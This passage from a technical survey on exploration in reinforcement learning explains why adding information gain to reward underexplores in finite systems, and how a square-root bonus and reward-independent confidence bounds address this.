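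Neither guarantee covers the early stage of learning. The formula with H describes small errors, so it applies only once the estimate is fairly good. If an early estimate wrongly gives a parameter no weight, the learner does not try to measure it, and the mistake can persist. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore add a little uniform exploration, and Lee and colleagues add a small constant to every parameter's weight in their analysis. Lee and colleagues also assume that the starting policy already gives enough data to identify all the parameters, even if slowly. The theorem of Mania and colleagues does not cover the early stage either.

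The data are also suited to only one task. H-UCRL, which explores for a single reward, did much worse than OPAX when the task changed. Prajapat and colleagues model the dynamics with a Gaussian process, and their second algorithm learns them only as far as the current reward requires. It stays safe throughout and provably gets close to the best safe performance in finite time.

### When information gain is too small a bonus

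Active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience, combines exploration with the pursuit of reward by scoring each action by its expected reward plus the information the agent expects to gain. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that this sum goes wrong in systems with finitely many states, because information gain shrinks too fast.

As the number of visits N to a state and action grows, the information gain about the transition probabilities falls as 1/N, but the value shortfall, the amount by which the agent may underestimate what follows, falls only as 1/√N. An exploration bonus keeps the agent optimistic only if it is at least as large as the shortfall.

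Suppose an action succeeds half the time and success is worth 1. After N tries, the next one yields about 1/(2N) nats, and the typical error in the estimated value is 0.5/√N:

| Tries | Information gain (nats) | Typical error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Multiplying the information gain by a fixed weight only postpones the problem. With a weight of 10, the bonus is large enough up to 100 tries and too small after that. If bad luck has made the estimate for the best action too low by then, the agent switches to another action and collects no more data on the best one, so the estimate stays too low.

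Kandemir and Çelikok construct a system with four states, two actions and two steps in which this happens with probability at least 1/24. When it does, the agent plays the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The standard active inference agent, which picks actions partly at random, also has linear regret, but because it never stops choosing bad actions.

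The square root of information gain has the right size. In the example, √(gain/2) is exactly 0.5/√N. An agent that uses this square root, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor, has regret that grows as the square root of the number of steps. With a fixed reward, this is still no improvement over existing methods, since the agent's regret bound is larger than that of Bayes-UCBVI, which computes its confidence width for the current task's values, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states.

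This result concerns agents that add information gain to a reward. An agent that only explores has no reward to outweigh a shrinking bonus, so Ménard and colleagues could use a bonus of 1/n.

The comparison reverses when someone chooses the rewards after seeing the agent's data. A width computed for one task is valid for any task fixed in advance, but an adversary can pick a task on which the estimates happen to be wrong. Bayes-UCBVI can then lose almost as much as an agent that never learns. The square root of information gain doesn't depend on the reward, so it bounds the error for every task at once. If an agent uses it with a uniform prior, its regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes.

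This protection can require more data. Kandemir and Çelikok construct systems with S states in which the adversary also chooses the starting states. In these systems, every agent has about S^(1/4) times as much regret as with a fixed reward, and agents that don't treat past rewards as evidence about the dynamics have about √S times as much. With 100 states, these factors are about 3 and 10, so reaching the same average regret takes about 10 and 100 times as much data. The larger requirement, S times as much data, matches the increase that Jin and colleagues found for learning a finite system before the task is known. Rewards that the adversary fixes before the first episode require no extra data.

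OPAX's planning guarantee also holds for tasks that someone picks after inspecting the model, because the confidence band doesn't depend on the cost function. The task-directed guarantees hold only for the task used to guide exploration.
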